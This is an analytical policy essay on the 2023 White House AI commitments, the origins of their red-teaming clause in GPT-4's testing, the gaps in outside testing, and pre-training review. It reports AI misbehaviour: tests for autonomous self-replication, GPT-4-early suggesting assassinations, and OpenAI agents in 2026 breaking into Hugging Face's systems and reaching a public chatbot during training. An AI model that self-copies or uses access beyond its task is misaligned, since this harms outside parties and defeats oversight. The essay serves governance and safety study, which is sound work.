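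OpenAI was more cautious about audits in June than Altman, its chief executive, had been four weeks earlier. He had called independent audits "very important", while the company wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models improve. It left open how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives, what to assess a model against, and how to allow for a system that keeps changing. The pledge doesn't settle any of these questions either. The companies promised to use experts but gave no procedure for selecting them and no standard for them to apply.

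Ten days later Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing, and he repeated the sentence about voluntary commitments word for word (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*). Kennedy had asked for a list of the dangerous capability evaluations that OpenAI uses. Altman sent him the GPT-4 system card for inclusion in the Senate record, with page references to the evaluations and the safeguards. So a month before the pledge, OpenAI officially used GPT-4's testing to explain what such testing consists of. But Altman sent this answer to Congress, while the White House was drafting the pledge, so it doesn't prove that anyone at the White House worked from the card.

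Altman had recommended on 16 May that models be required to pass specific tests before release, and Kennedy had also asked him for those tests. Altman sent no list. He said OpenAI sometimes sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain share of outputs in a risk category, and at other times judges more broadly whether its understanding of the risks has "converged" to a stable point. A safety board reviews models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than earlier ones, while small changes to existing models get only some of the tests.

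The clause resembles this practice more than it resembles Altman's proposals in the hearing. It sets no pass marks, and its strictest demands apply to models more powerful than those already on the market. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that, on licensing, he was thinking of future systems, not what current models could do. In June OpenAI wanted registration and licensing for models likely to outperform any that developers had already shown to be safe. The July scope rule, which excludes GPT-4 and everything weaker, sets nearly the same threshold.

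That similarity could also have arisen without OpenAI's influence, because every company with products on sale had a reason to prefer a rule that started with the next generation of models.

### How the text was negotiated

*Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023), a CNN report from the day of the announcement, gives the fullest press account of the drafting. The White House and the companies wrote the commitments in a "monthslong back-and-forth" that began with the May meeting. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, had been managing the administration's AI policy. Officials also consulted AI safety and ethics experts from outside the industry. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the White House had also consulted a number of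 other countries.

So the text had many contributors, including seven companies with different interests and an unknown number of outside advisers. Neither report says who proposed the red-teaming clause or mentions GPT-4's testing.

Two details in Diamond are consistent with the clause having come from GPT-4's testing. First, most of the seven companies already red-teamed their models internally, but the pledge was the first time all of them had promised to let outsiders test before release. The new part for the group was therefore the part OpenAI had drawn attention to in March. Second, White House officials acknowledged that some companies were already carrying out some of the commitments. That fits OpenAI well, but it also fits Anthropic, and the officials in the report gave no examples.

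Reed gave a different reason for the government's interest. He told CNN that external red teaming would "help pave the way for government oversight and regulation". A regulator or licensing body might eventually do the testing itself. He also said the White House had pressed throughout for the most robust commitments possible because the technology industry had fended off oversight a decade earlier. His account suggests that the administration wanted a step towards regulation and was willing to build on what companies already did, whichever company had done it first.

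Nobody who negotiated the pledge, on either side, appears to have said publicly that the red-teaming clause came from GPT-4's testing, so no part of the clause shows documented influence under the grading used here. This silence is weak evidence against that origin, because the talks were private. Officials announcing an agreement among seven competitors also had little reason to credit one of them, and the other six companies had even less.

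### The DEF CON event, a different kind of outside test

On 4 May, the day of the meeting with the executives, the White House also announced a public test of AI models at DEF CON, a hacker convention held each August in Las Vegas. Fortune (2023), carrying an Associated Press story, reported an "independent commitment" by leading AI developers to take part. The developers named were Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies had agreed to this government-brokered external testing before negotiations over the July pledge began.

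The DEF CON exercise was designed very differently from GPT-4's testing. OpenAI had given more than 50 specialists early access to one unreleased model, while the White House expected thousands of people at DEF CON to test existing systems from several firms. Participants would try to trick models, presented side by side, into misbehaving. Software built by the data company Scale AI would pass their messages to the models, but researchers in machine learning and security would analyse the conversations afterwards. The organisers planned to write a paper and release anonymised data. The stated aim was to see how the models measured up against the AI Bill of Rights and the Risk Management Framework.

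Each design suits a different task. A crowd brings persistence and variety, which helps when the task is to find some phrasing that gets past a chatbot's refusals. It's much less useful for judging whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, where one chemist is more useful than a thousand hobbyists. A public event is also a bad place to test what a model reveals about weapons, since the testers would learn it along with the company. The DEF CON participants couldn't prevent a bad release, because they were testing systems that already existed.

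For commitment 1, the negotiators chose a design much closer to GPT-4's testing than to DEF CON's, with domain experts and attention to weapons and self-replication. The DEF CON design is nearer to the bounties and contests of commitment 4. But OpenAI's bounty programme, launched on 11 April, is another possible model for that commitment, since it paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities.

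The DEF CON event took place after the first companies had signed the pledge in July, so only the plan for it could have affected the text. The two groups of companies also overlap only partly. Amazon, Inflection and Meta signed in July but were not among the developers named for DEF CON. Nvidia and Stability AI were named for DEF CON but did not sign until September. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, was also named but never became one of the sixteen signatories. The White House seems to have been running two separate efforts with some of the same companies, a public event open to the hackers who attended and a private negotiation about what companies would do themselves.

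### Other places the clause could have come from

The term "red-teaming" and the idea behind it were used in computer security before generative AI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that many AI companies had already adopted the practice. This background explains the clause's use of the word, its attention to cyber capabilities, and its reminder that offensive skills have defensive uses, a point security specialists often make.

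It doesn't explain why the clause extends to chemistry, discrimination and self-copying. Much of the clause calls for finding out what a model can do and whom it might harm, which goes beyond testing a system's defences. OpenAI had used the term in this broader sense for GPT-4, as had other AI companies.

In its June comment, OpenAI cited two records of its red teaming, the system cards for GPT-4 and for its image generator, DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 came first, so OpenAI was already recruiting outside experts and publishing a card about the results before GPT-4. DALL-E 2's testing could account for those parts of the pledge, and for the attention to bias, since images can stereotype people as readily as text can. It can't account for the items on cyber capabilities, tool use or self-replication, because an image generator doesn't write attack code or rent servers.

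Ee and O'Brien link the priority on biological and cyber risks to existing concerns in Washington. Senior cybersecurity officials had warned that attackers could use future models to plan cyberattacks or interfere with elections. Two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether advanced AI could help someone develop bioweapons or new pathogens. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had also briefed leading laboratories on cybersecurity. Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, sat in on the May meeting.

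Officials already worried about weapons, which best explains the clause's opening line about "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". GPT-4's testing may still have affected the detail. The particular worry that a model could lower the barriers for someone without training matches what OpenAI's testers had found, but the same worry comes naturally to anyone who thinks about bioweapons for a living.

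The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the only alternative source for the clause that the July text names. Commitment 2 lists it as an example of the shared standards that companies might adopt, alongside "future standards related to red-teaming, safety, and societal risks". The mention of future standards suggests that the drafters didn't think the framework already supplied one for red teaming.

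The NIST framework most closely matches the clause's item on bias and discrimination. Ee and O'Brien contrast the framework, which covers national security alongside privacy and fairness, with the pledge, which puts more emphasis on safety and security. So something other than NIST moved weapons and cyberattacks to the top of the clause's list. The framework's influence on the pledge as a whole is documented, since the pledge cites it, but its influence on commitment 1 is inferred.

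In May 2023 Google DeepMind published a post, "An early warning system for novel AI risks", with a paper by Toby Shevlane and others on evaluating models for extreme risks. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, includes a table of the positions of three leading laboratories, compiled in a search that took nine person-hours. According to the table, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all backed evaluation of models by outsiders before release, and the DeepMind post is listed as one source of that support. Wei, Moulange and colleagues also noted that the Shevlane paper recommended investment in a wider system of evaluators that would include academic researchers.

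This literature can explain why the companies agreed to look for severe dangers and why commitment 6 mentions evaluations of "dangerous capabilities", but it is an unlikely source for the item on bias and discrimination. The table also needs some care as evidence of the pledge's origins, because Wei and colleagues cite the July pledge itself for Google's support for red teaming before release.

Their entry for Anthropic matters more. Anthropic had argued that red teaming before release should be mandatory, Amodei attended the May meeting, and his company signed the pledge in July. Everything that makes OpenAI a plausible author of the clause also applies to Anthropic, except OpenAI's famous published example.

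### How strong the evidence is for each part

The table gives a grade to each part of the clause and to the scope rule. The grades concern descent from GPT-4's testing only.

| Part of the pledge | Rival or additional sources | Evidence of descent from GPT-4's testing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external red teaming | Computer security; Anthropic; Google DeepMind; the DEF CON plan | Shared authorship |
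| "Independent domain experts" | DALL-E 2's testing; calls by Blumenthal and Marcus for independent access | Shared authorship, though OpenAI wanted a looser kind of independence than Marcus did |
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | National security officials; research on extreme risks | Resemblance |
| Cyber capabilities | Computer security; government cybersecurity briefings | Resemblance |
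| Tool use and control of physical systems | ARC's work with Anthropic | Resemblance |
| Self-replication | ARC's work with Anthropic | Shared authorship |
| Bias and discrimination | NIST framework; AI Bill of Rights; DALL-E 2's testing | Resemblance |
| Limit to models beyond the current frontier | Every signatory's interest in exempting products already on sale | Shared authorship at most; the idea came from OpenAI's licensing proposals, not from the testing |

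Some of the resemblances may reflect real influence from GPT-4's testing. OpenAI told the Senate about its weapons tests as well as its self-replication tests, and someone in the negotiations may well have consulted the system card. The weapons and cyber items get a lower grade because they would very likely have been in the pledge anyway. When another source is enough to explain an item, its match with GPT-4's testing is weak evidence of influence.

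### Why self-replication is the best clue

Self-replication is the least expected item on the list, and it would have looked out of place in a White House document a few months earlier. It doesn't come from civil-rights law or the usual concerns of security officials, and in spring 2023 few people outside a small research community were testing for it.

The item almost certainly goes back to ARC. ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4, said on its website that its evaluations were then focused on autonomous replication. Its testers simulated the result of any action that could do harm. If the model emailed a stranger, for instance, a researcher intercepted the email and wrote the reply.

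The pledge's wording is a slight hint about how the idea got there. ARC wrote of "autonomous replication", and OpenAI's system card followed it with "autonomously replicate". The July text has "self-replicate", in quotation marks, as though the drafters had borrowed the word. They may have taken it from Altman, who used it in front of Kennedy. But the word is ordinary, and OpenAI's card also used "self-replication" in a footnote. The pledge also leaves out the other half of Altman's phrase, about a model escaping from the company.

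Anthropic could just as easily have supplied the self-replication item. ARC Evals was working with both Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, so two of the four companies at the May meeting knew its tests first-hand. If Anthropic proposed the wording, the clause and GPT-4's testing would both have drawn on ARC's work, but the clause would not have come from that testing.

Whoever proposed the clause, the companies agreed in the July pledge to give self-replication, the subject of ARC's work, "significant attention", but each kept the decision to develop or release a model for itself, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. ARC Evals had written that if a model brought a significant risk of global catastrophe, that decision "can't lie only with the company that creates it". The team was considering safety standards, and perhaps certification, for companies that reached its threshold.

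## What did the pledge leave out?

The July 2023 pledge left seven practical points about outside testing open: who counts as independent, what access testers get, how long they have, whether they see the final model, whether they may publish, what result would stop a release, and who checks that companies keep their word. In practice, GPT-4's testers had some time and some freedom to publish, but the companies did not promise to repeat either. Their access was mixed, because they saw versions with few safeguards but ARC could not fine-tune any of them. On the other four points, GPT-4's testing offered no example to copy.

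| Point left open | What happened with GPT-4 | Dropped, or missing from both? |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as independent | OpenAI picked the testers and paid at least some of them | Missing from both |
| What access testers get | Versions with few safeguards; no fine-tuning for ARC | Early versions dropped; fine-tuning missing from both |
| How long they have | Several months, at 10 to 40 hours each | Dropped |
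| Whether they see the final model | They saw only earlier versions | Missing from both |
| Whether they may publish | Many gave interviews; ARC posted its own update | Dropped |
| What result would stop a release | OpenAI named none | Missing from both |
| Who checks | Nobody outside OpenAI | Missing from both |

"Dropped" means only that OpenAI did something for GPT-4 that the companies did not promise to do. OpenAI had done it by choice, for one model, so the negotiators would have had to turn a practice into a rule to include it in the pledge. No public draft of the pledge appears to show anyone proposing or removing such a rule.

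### What GPT-4's testers had

GPT-4's testers worked over several months, long enough to see the model change. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, looked at how it might help with a cyberattack on military systems. She told the Financial Times that she hadn't expected such a detailed guide, but she and other security testers found that the answers became considerably safer over time. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and still found overt stereotypes in later versions. Testers who see a model only once can't find out whether the developer has fixed the faults they report.

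The companies promised no minimum testing period. In spring 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry a new testing protocol so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May, according to three people whose accounts appeared in the Sun Journal. External testers may have had more time. In *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, a 2024 Sherwood News article based on interviews with four red teamers, one GPT-4o tester described receiving five or six versions over three months. Neither the hurry nor the three months would breach the clause.

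Within a month of GPT-4's launch, more than a dozen of its testers had spoken to the Financial Times, and ARC had posted its own account. Readers learned about Andrew White's nerve agent from the newspaper, not from OpenAI. It is less clear how far OpenAI had agreed to this openness, and the testers may have had the opportunity to publish but never the right. By 2024, OpenAI usually asked red teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements covering some details of the vulnerabilities they found, Sherwood News reported, and two testers would speak only anonymously for that reason.

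Under the pledge, the company does the reporting and may withhold dangerous results that it judges irresponsible to disclose. Some secrecy is sensible, but a tester can publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. Outside testers can also weigh that risk, as ARC's evaluation team did in 2023 when it published its first report on language-model agents with a discussion of the dangers of publishing it. The companies could have promised testers the right to state their overall findings, but they did not, so a company can forbid this by contract and still keep every commitment.

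The clause also leaves out which version of a model outsiders should test. OpenAI had given its outside testers GPT-4-early, which had few safeguards. When Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video start-up Waymark, pretended to be an anti-AI radical, GPT-4-early suggested assassinating named leaders in the field and gave reasons for each. He compared that version to a car without seat belts, needlessly dangerous but not on the road. The public never had access to it, but the finding still matters after launch because a user who gets round the safeguards can reach whatever abilities the underlying model has. A company could meet the clause by showing outsiders only the finished product, with all its refusals in place.

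### Who counts as independent

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) described OpenAI's testers as "hand-picked". In their July pledge, the companies used a stronger word, "independent", but did not define it. The case of Haize Labs, which sells red teaming as a service, suggests that a definition would be hard to write. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that AI models need a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". He also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs to red-team GPT-4o, and that Anthropic was a customer. A usable definition would have to settle whether such a firm counts as independent, and whether the problem is the fee itself or the developer's freedom to hire a more agreeable tester next time.

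Testers can have ties to a developer other than payment. OpenAI's instructions encouraged Labenz, who runs an AI start-up, to use the private preview to explore "new potential features and products" as well as existing uses. That gave him a commercial opportunity, whether or not it affected his judgement of the risks.

ARC's evaluation team, now called METR, came closest to being an independent body in GPT-4's testing. METR has since written that it never intended to claim to have audited anything, or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that there had been some confusion on the point.

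When OpenAI released GPT-4, it committed itself to independent auditing, but the word "audit" doesn't appear in the pledge. The signatories left out a kind of independence that OpenAI had publicly said it wanted, though not one that GPT-4's testing had included.

### The tests OpenAI said were still needed

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would next need to run experiments on the final version of the deployed model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about the released model's risky abilities. By OpenAI's own account, the evidence on self-replication was not yet reliable when GPT-4 went on sale.

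The pledge required neither experiment. A company could therefore keep its promise to give self-replication "significant attention" by repeating what ARC had done, on an earlier version and without fine-tuning. OpenAI had described that kind of test as insufficient four months before the pledge. ARC agreed. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, quoted ARC calling its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons" in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up?*, which compares those efforts with NIST's risk framework.

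Testing the final version would have delayed releases. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. OpenAI generated GPT-4's written exam answers with a version from 23 February 2023 that it described as non-final, so the finished model was less than three weeks old when the company released it on 14 March. A developer would have to stop changing the model and hold back a product that was ready to sell while outsiders tested it. The delay may explain why seven competitors didn't promise such testing, though none of them appears to have given a reason.

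External testing close to release was still possible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, 65 red teamers tested "final model candidates" in the last phase, though a candidate is not necessarily the version released to the public.

Fine-tuning access is harder to promise. A tester who can retrain a model can also train away its refusals, so the developer would want to limit who gets such access and what happens to the retrained copy. These are reasons to set conditions on access, but testers without fine-tuning still face the problem OpenAI had identified, that a model may fail at a task because nobody has trained it to succeed. In the system card, OpenAI gave no reason for withholding fine-tuning from ARC.

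### Findings that informed but did not bind

Neither OpenAI in March nor the seven companies in July named a finding that would keep a model off the market. In its card, OpenAI did recommend that other developers take a precautionary approach and require "assurance of sufficient safety" above "a safety critical threshold". It didn't say where that threshold lies or who would decide that a model had crossed it. The pledge contains no such principle. Its nearest phrase is "fitness for deployment", and the companies didn't say what would make a model unfit.

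OpenAI's forecasting exercise shows how outside findings worked without such a rule. Outside forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months would reduce what the company called acceleration risk. This is the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner.

The forecasters did not recommend a delay, and they had no power to order one. Recommending one would have meant weighing the lower risk against six more months without the product. OpenAI had asked them only for predictions and kept that judgment for itself.

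OpenAI responded to the forecasters' other prediction, that a quieter launch would help. Based on its recent releases, it said quieter publicity can do little when a model has striking new abilities that anyone can try. It did not directly address delay. It described the launch in general terms, as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, so readers can't tell how much the forecast affected its decision.

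The forecasting method was experimental, which is a fair reason not to tie a launch to the result. A company could still commit in advance to publish its reasons whenever it goes against such advice, even without confidence in the method. The signatories did not promise this. They also did not name races between developers among the five areas for attention, so the red-teaming clause leaves out acceleration, a risk that OpenAI studied for GPT-4.

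### The critics' case

O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noticed that the commitments didn't detail who would "hold the companies accountable". They were right, since the text names no auditor, inspector or penalty. They were a little generous in writing that some commitments called for "third-party oversight", because experts who test a model at the developer's invitation and then give the developer their findings don't oversee it.

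The companies made their pledge at the White House in July, with no outside body to check whether they kept it. GPT-4's testing had no outside checker either, but OpenAI hadn't made a public promise that needed one. Outsiders can compare the companies' published reports with the pledge, as Wang and colleagues later did, but they can judge only what the companies disclose. James Steyer, head of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press that history showed many technology companies don't "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Four days after the signing, Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported experts' warnings that the agreement lacked teeth.

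Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, made a different complaint to NPR (2023). He argued that established companies can "game" such agreements to their own benefit while newcomers have no say. This criticism fits the red-teaming clause poorly, because a newcomer that hadn't signed owed nothing, and a small signatory owed no red teaming under the July scope rule unless it built the industry's most powerful model. His point has more force if legislators later base a law on the pledge, because the companies involved would then have helped write rules for everyone else.

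Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had red-teamed GPT-4, raised a more fundamental objection before the pledge existed. He wrote that the experience had taught him "that red teaming alone is not enough", and he explained why in a March 2023 interview with Marketplace. Traditional red teaming mostly protects the system being tested, but GPT-4 could affect things outside the system, such as public trust, that a developer can't repair by retraining its model. If a flood of convincing fake messages overwhelms a government office, the weakness that matters is in the office's ability to cope with them.

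He proposed adding "violet teaming", in which testers would identify how a model might harm an institution, and the developer would then help people use the same model to build tools to defend that institution. One tool might read large amounts of text to detect whether someone was using AI for fraud or manipulation. The defenders would need access before the model's public release, and neither GPT-4's testing nor the pledge provided for that.

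The pledge addresses a small part of his concern. In commitment 5, the companies promised methods such as watermarks, hidden marks that help people recognise AI-generated content. But this covers only sound and images, while GPT-4 writes text. In the red-teaming clause, the companies acknowledged that cyber capabilities can help defenders, but did not promise defenders anything.

The institutional part of Ovadya's argument holds against the pledge. A more specific pledge, one that set the testers' hours, access and right to publish, would have produced better red teaming but would not have answered his objection. He did not object to red teaming as one tool among several, and the pledge contains seven other commitments.

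Other researchers have since extended the same criticism. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the usual exercise as four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the model, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and use the evidence to improve the model and test its successors. GPT-4's expert testing followed these steps closely, and the July clause fits them too. The report criticises this approach because the public has no part in judging a system until it has been built.

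Ovadya suggested that panels of ordinary people, chosen at random to represent everyone affected, should decide where the limits lie. On his advice, Meta had run small pilots of such panels in five countries, on the subject of climate misinformation on Facebook. A panel would be too slow to examine every new model, but it could set limits in advance for the experts to test against. Those limits would provide the stopping rule that both GPT-4's testing and the pledge lack.

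### The defence of loose wording

The pledge's defenders can point out that the science of safety evaluation was unsettled in 2023. The companies themselves described safety evaluation, including red teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry" in which more work remained. ARC had not settled when an evaluator should tell a company to hold a model back. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the government's own risk framework, from NIST, recommends regular "go/no-go" decisions about deployment but deliberately doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

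Critics who wanted a firm standard had trouble proposing a workable one. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thought regulators should make companies "prove that they're going to do no harm" before release. Nobody can prove that about a general-purpose system, because its makers don't know everything people will use it for. Any pass mark for bioweapons risk in the July 2023 pledge would have been a guess.

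The immaturity of evaluation science justifies the missing pass marks and perhaps some of the silence on fine-tuning, but not much else. Even without a better theory of evaluation, a company could have promised to give testers a month, let them publish their conclusions, and disclose whom it paid.

Even the excuse for having no stopping rule did not last long. Thirteen months after the pledge, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) included such a rule. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below, and would continue developing one only if it scored "high" or below. OpenAI sets the levels and awards the scores, so the rule provides no independent check on the company, but it shows that a developer could write down a threshold while the science was still unsettled.

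Another defence is that loose wording got seven companies to sign. This is plausible, since stricter terms give each company more to refuse, and Amazon, Meta and Inflection had less of a record of outside testing than OpenAI did. But it is an inference, as no negotiator appears to have said publicly that anyone loosened the clause to win a signature. White House officials told reporters at the time that they would welcome more companies. Eight joined in September, under terms that were less demanding in some respects, which is weak evidence that softer terms attract signatories.

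Some evidence points the other way. Sam Altman had asked the Senate in May for independent audits and for tests that a model must pass. On the day of the signing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that his company supported a "licensing regime for highly capable models". Leaders of at least two signatories therefore publicly favoured stricter rules than the ones they signed. They may have wanted those rules only as law, which would bind their competitors too. If one company alone promises to hold back an unsafe model, a rival may still release one. That risk could explain why the companies promised no stopping rule, but not why they did not mention publication, which would do each of them little harm.

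The third defence, that the pledge was a temporary measure, is the best documented. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation took over. President Biden said that day that managing the risk would need "new laws, regulations and oversight", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, promised to build on the pledge with legislation. On this view, it was up to legislators to fill the seven gaps, and a stopgap that took effect immediately was better than a perfect text a year later.

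In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that went beyond the voluntary commitments, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. Because it was not a statute, his successor could cancel it. The Trump administration rolled back the Biden-era oversight rules in January 2025, according to Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, although in 2026 the administration announced that it intended to test frontier models before release.

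The defence therefore explains the clause better than it justifies it. A temporary text can be vague if something firmer is coming, and in July 2023 the White House had reason to hope it was. But in case that hope failed, the drafters could have included a date for revising the clause, or a promise to adopt fixed terms for testers if Congress hadn't acted within two years. They did neither. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, written in 2026, describes a system in which the companies racing to sell AI products still decide whether those products are safe. It also notes that in December 2025 the White House issued an order against state regulation.

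## What became of OpenAI's idea of independent review before training?

OpenAI published the idea in February 2023, less than a month before it released GPT-4, but had not put it into practice by the end of November 2026. The July 2023 pledge does not mention it. OpenAI did let outsiders look at its models at earlier stages over those years, and in November 2026 it signed up four organisations to examine models during training as well as afterwards. But none of its main policies and proposals from the period appears to give an outsider a role before a training run starts.

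### Five ideas, some firmer than others

OpenAI proposed the idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about how it meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. One short paragraph of the post contains five proposals for outside control.

| Idea in the February 2023 post | How firmly OpenAI put it | Counterpart in the July 2023 pledge |
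|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | "Important", with more detail promised that year | External red teaming, but no audits |
| Independent review before training | "At some point, it may be important" | None |
| Limits on the growth of computing power used for new models | Same hedge, and only for the most advanced developers | None |
| Public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing it | "Important" | None |
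| Government insight into training runs above a certain scale | "Important" | None |

OpenAI used its firmest wording for audits, saying it was among the developers that should "submit" to them. It hedged its wording on review before training with "at some point" and "may", and didn't explain how anyone would know that the point had arrived or who would do the reviewing.

Commitment 2, on shared standards and exchanging information, comes closest to the missing ideas. The promised forum could have produced a standard for halting a training run, but the companies did not promise such a standard. A company can also tell a government about a finished model's dangerous abilities without mentioning the larger model it is about to train. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 later required developers to report on their largest training runs.

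OpenAI's hedged wording may explain why the pledge left out review before training and limits on computing power. It can't explain why the pledge left out stopping standards and government insight, which OpenAI had called important without qualification. The other companies knew of these ideas, since the ten people OpenAI thanked for reviewing drafts of its post included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. A likelier reason is that most of the missing ideas would have opened model development to outsiders or constrained it, while the pledge's testing duties begin with a public release.

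### What a reviewer could examine before a model exists

Before training, there is no model to prompt, so a reviewer would have to judge predictions and plans, much as a building inspector checks drawings before construction.

The predictions can be surprisingly good, because models get better at predicting text fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. A developer can therefore train small versions and extrapolate. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that it had forecast how well GPT-4 would predict its own code from models trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI conceded that particular abilities are harder to forecast. Skill at predicting code doesn't show whether a model can run a phishing attack, for example. To help with this, a reviewer could test the previous model for dangerous abilities and ask how far the new one is likely to exceed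 it.

The rest of the review would concern the developer's preparations:

- the training plan, including whether the model will run code, use tools or have any route to the internet;
- security, including who could copy the weights and how the company will isolate the model from other systems;
- stopping rules, including how often the company will test the model during training, what result would halt the run and who has the authority to halt it.

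A developer could put all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about developing a system, including its design and training, as well as decisions about deploying it.

Review before training could change more than testing before release can. GPT-4's testers could influence the safeguards and perhaps the release date, but OpenAI recruited them too late for them to advise against making the model.

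### What release testing misses

A model can cause harm before its release, and testing it just before release would have come too late for two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the other incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

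The month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It also disclosed that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. An outsider reviewing the security plan beforehand could have asked about this gap.

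Other failures are harder to foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access when the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The episode shows that release tests can miss failures, but it also counts against review before training, because an outsider reading a plan would hardly have predicted failures that OpenAI missed when testing a working model. OpenAI took the episode as support for deploying models gradually and learning from their use.

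Review before training also poses practical difficulties. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A review tied to large runs would therefore miss some of the improvement. The reviewer would also need the information developers guard most closely, including the kind of detail about size, training data and computing power that OpenAI kept out of GPT-4's technical report.

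### How readers took the post in 2023

In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want in the future, "when climate change starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might appreciate the thought but still wonder why the company wasn't starting now, and whether its profits would lead it to keep waiting for more proof. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's "at some point", because a developer that decides for itself when it needs a reviewer has a commercial reason to keep deciding that it doesn't need one yet.

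OpenAI had defended gradual deployment in the post, but Alexander thought there was a better argument for delaying caution and tried to reconstruct it. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones. If careful companies have a two-year lead over careless ones, they can use it up only once, and a slowdown is most useful just before dangerous models arrive. On this view, a company should hurry now and accept restraints later.

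He didn't believe it. OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models and image generators within months, so OpenAI had no lead to give up. Researchers told him they were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also depends on companies becoming careful just when their technology is most valuable. He mentioned an even more cynical theory from the commentator Brian Chau, that a company which calls its products dangerous is advertising how powerful they are, but he was unsure whether the theory was too cynical.

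Even so, Alexander welcomed the post because OpenAI had volunteered what looked like commitments, and critics could now try to hold the company to them. He guessed that the passage on audits referred to ARC's new evaluation project. The dates fit his guess, though ARC's test of GPT-4 was not an audit.

He also wanted OpenAI to specify in advance what would trigger its promises, especially the promise in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI and start helping it. In his reply, he left himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether this "ever went anywhere".

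### The promised detail on audits

By then OpenAI had published some triggers, though not for the charter promise, and had said a little more about audits in Altman's Senate testimony and its June comment to the NTIA. The closest it came to the promised follow-up was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), a set of internal rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, published on 18 December 2023.

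OpenAI returned to the subject in its December framework, but only in a sentence or two. It promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its scores for dangerous capabilities, and the accompanying safeguards, by reproducing the tests or reviewing the methods. In February it had wanted audits before the release of new systems, but the framework called for them at intervals chosen by an internal advisory group, or whenever the company's leaders or board asked. OpenAI didn't promise to publish the results.

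Stopping rules got far more attention than independent review before training. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI undertook to test its models before, during and after training, including whenever their "effective compute", which it did not define, more than doubled. The framework also set the limit on further development that appeared in GPT-4o's system card the following year. OpenAI would not develop a model further if it still scored "critical", the top level, after safeguards. A model would score "critical" if, for example, it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal human instruction. ARC had tested GPT-4 for a similar ability without any agreed consequence, but under the framework the result could, on paper, stop a model's development.

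OpenAI described the framework as another way to meet the July pledge, though the framework's limits on development go beyond the pledge's testing clauses. OpenAI kept every decision in-house. Its leaders appointed the advisory group and could act without consulting it, and only the board could overrule them. Outside auditors could tell OpenAI that it had scored a model wrongly, but they had no part in deciding whether to train one.

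Later frameworks did not change this. Under the 2025 update, the advisory group still advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies its risk process to models that OpenAI has already deployed to the public or, in some cases, to its own staff, so the process does not cover models that are only planned.

### A government test without a veto

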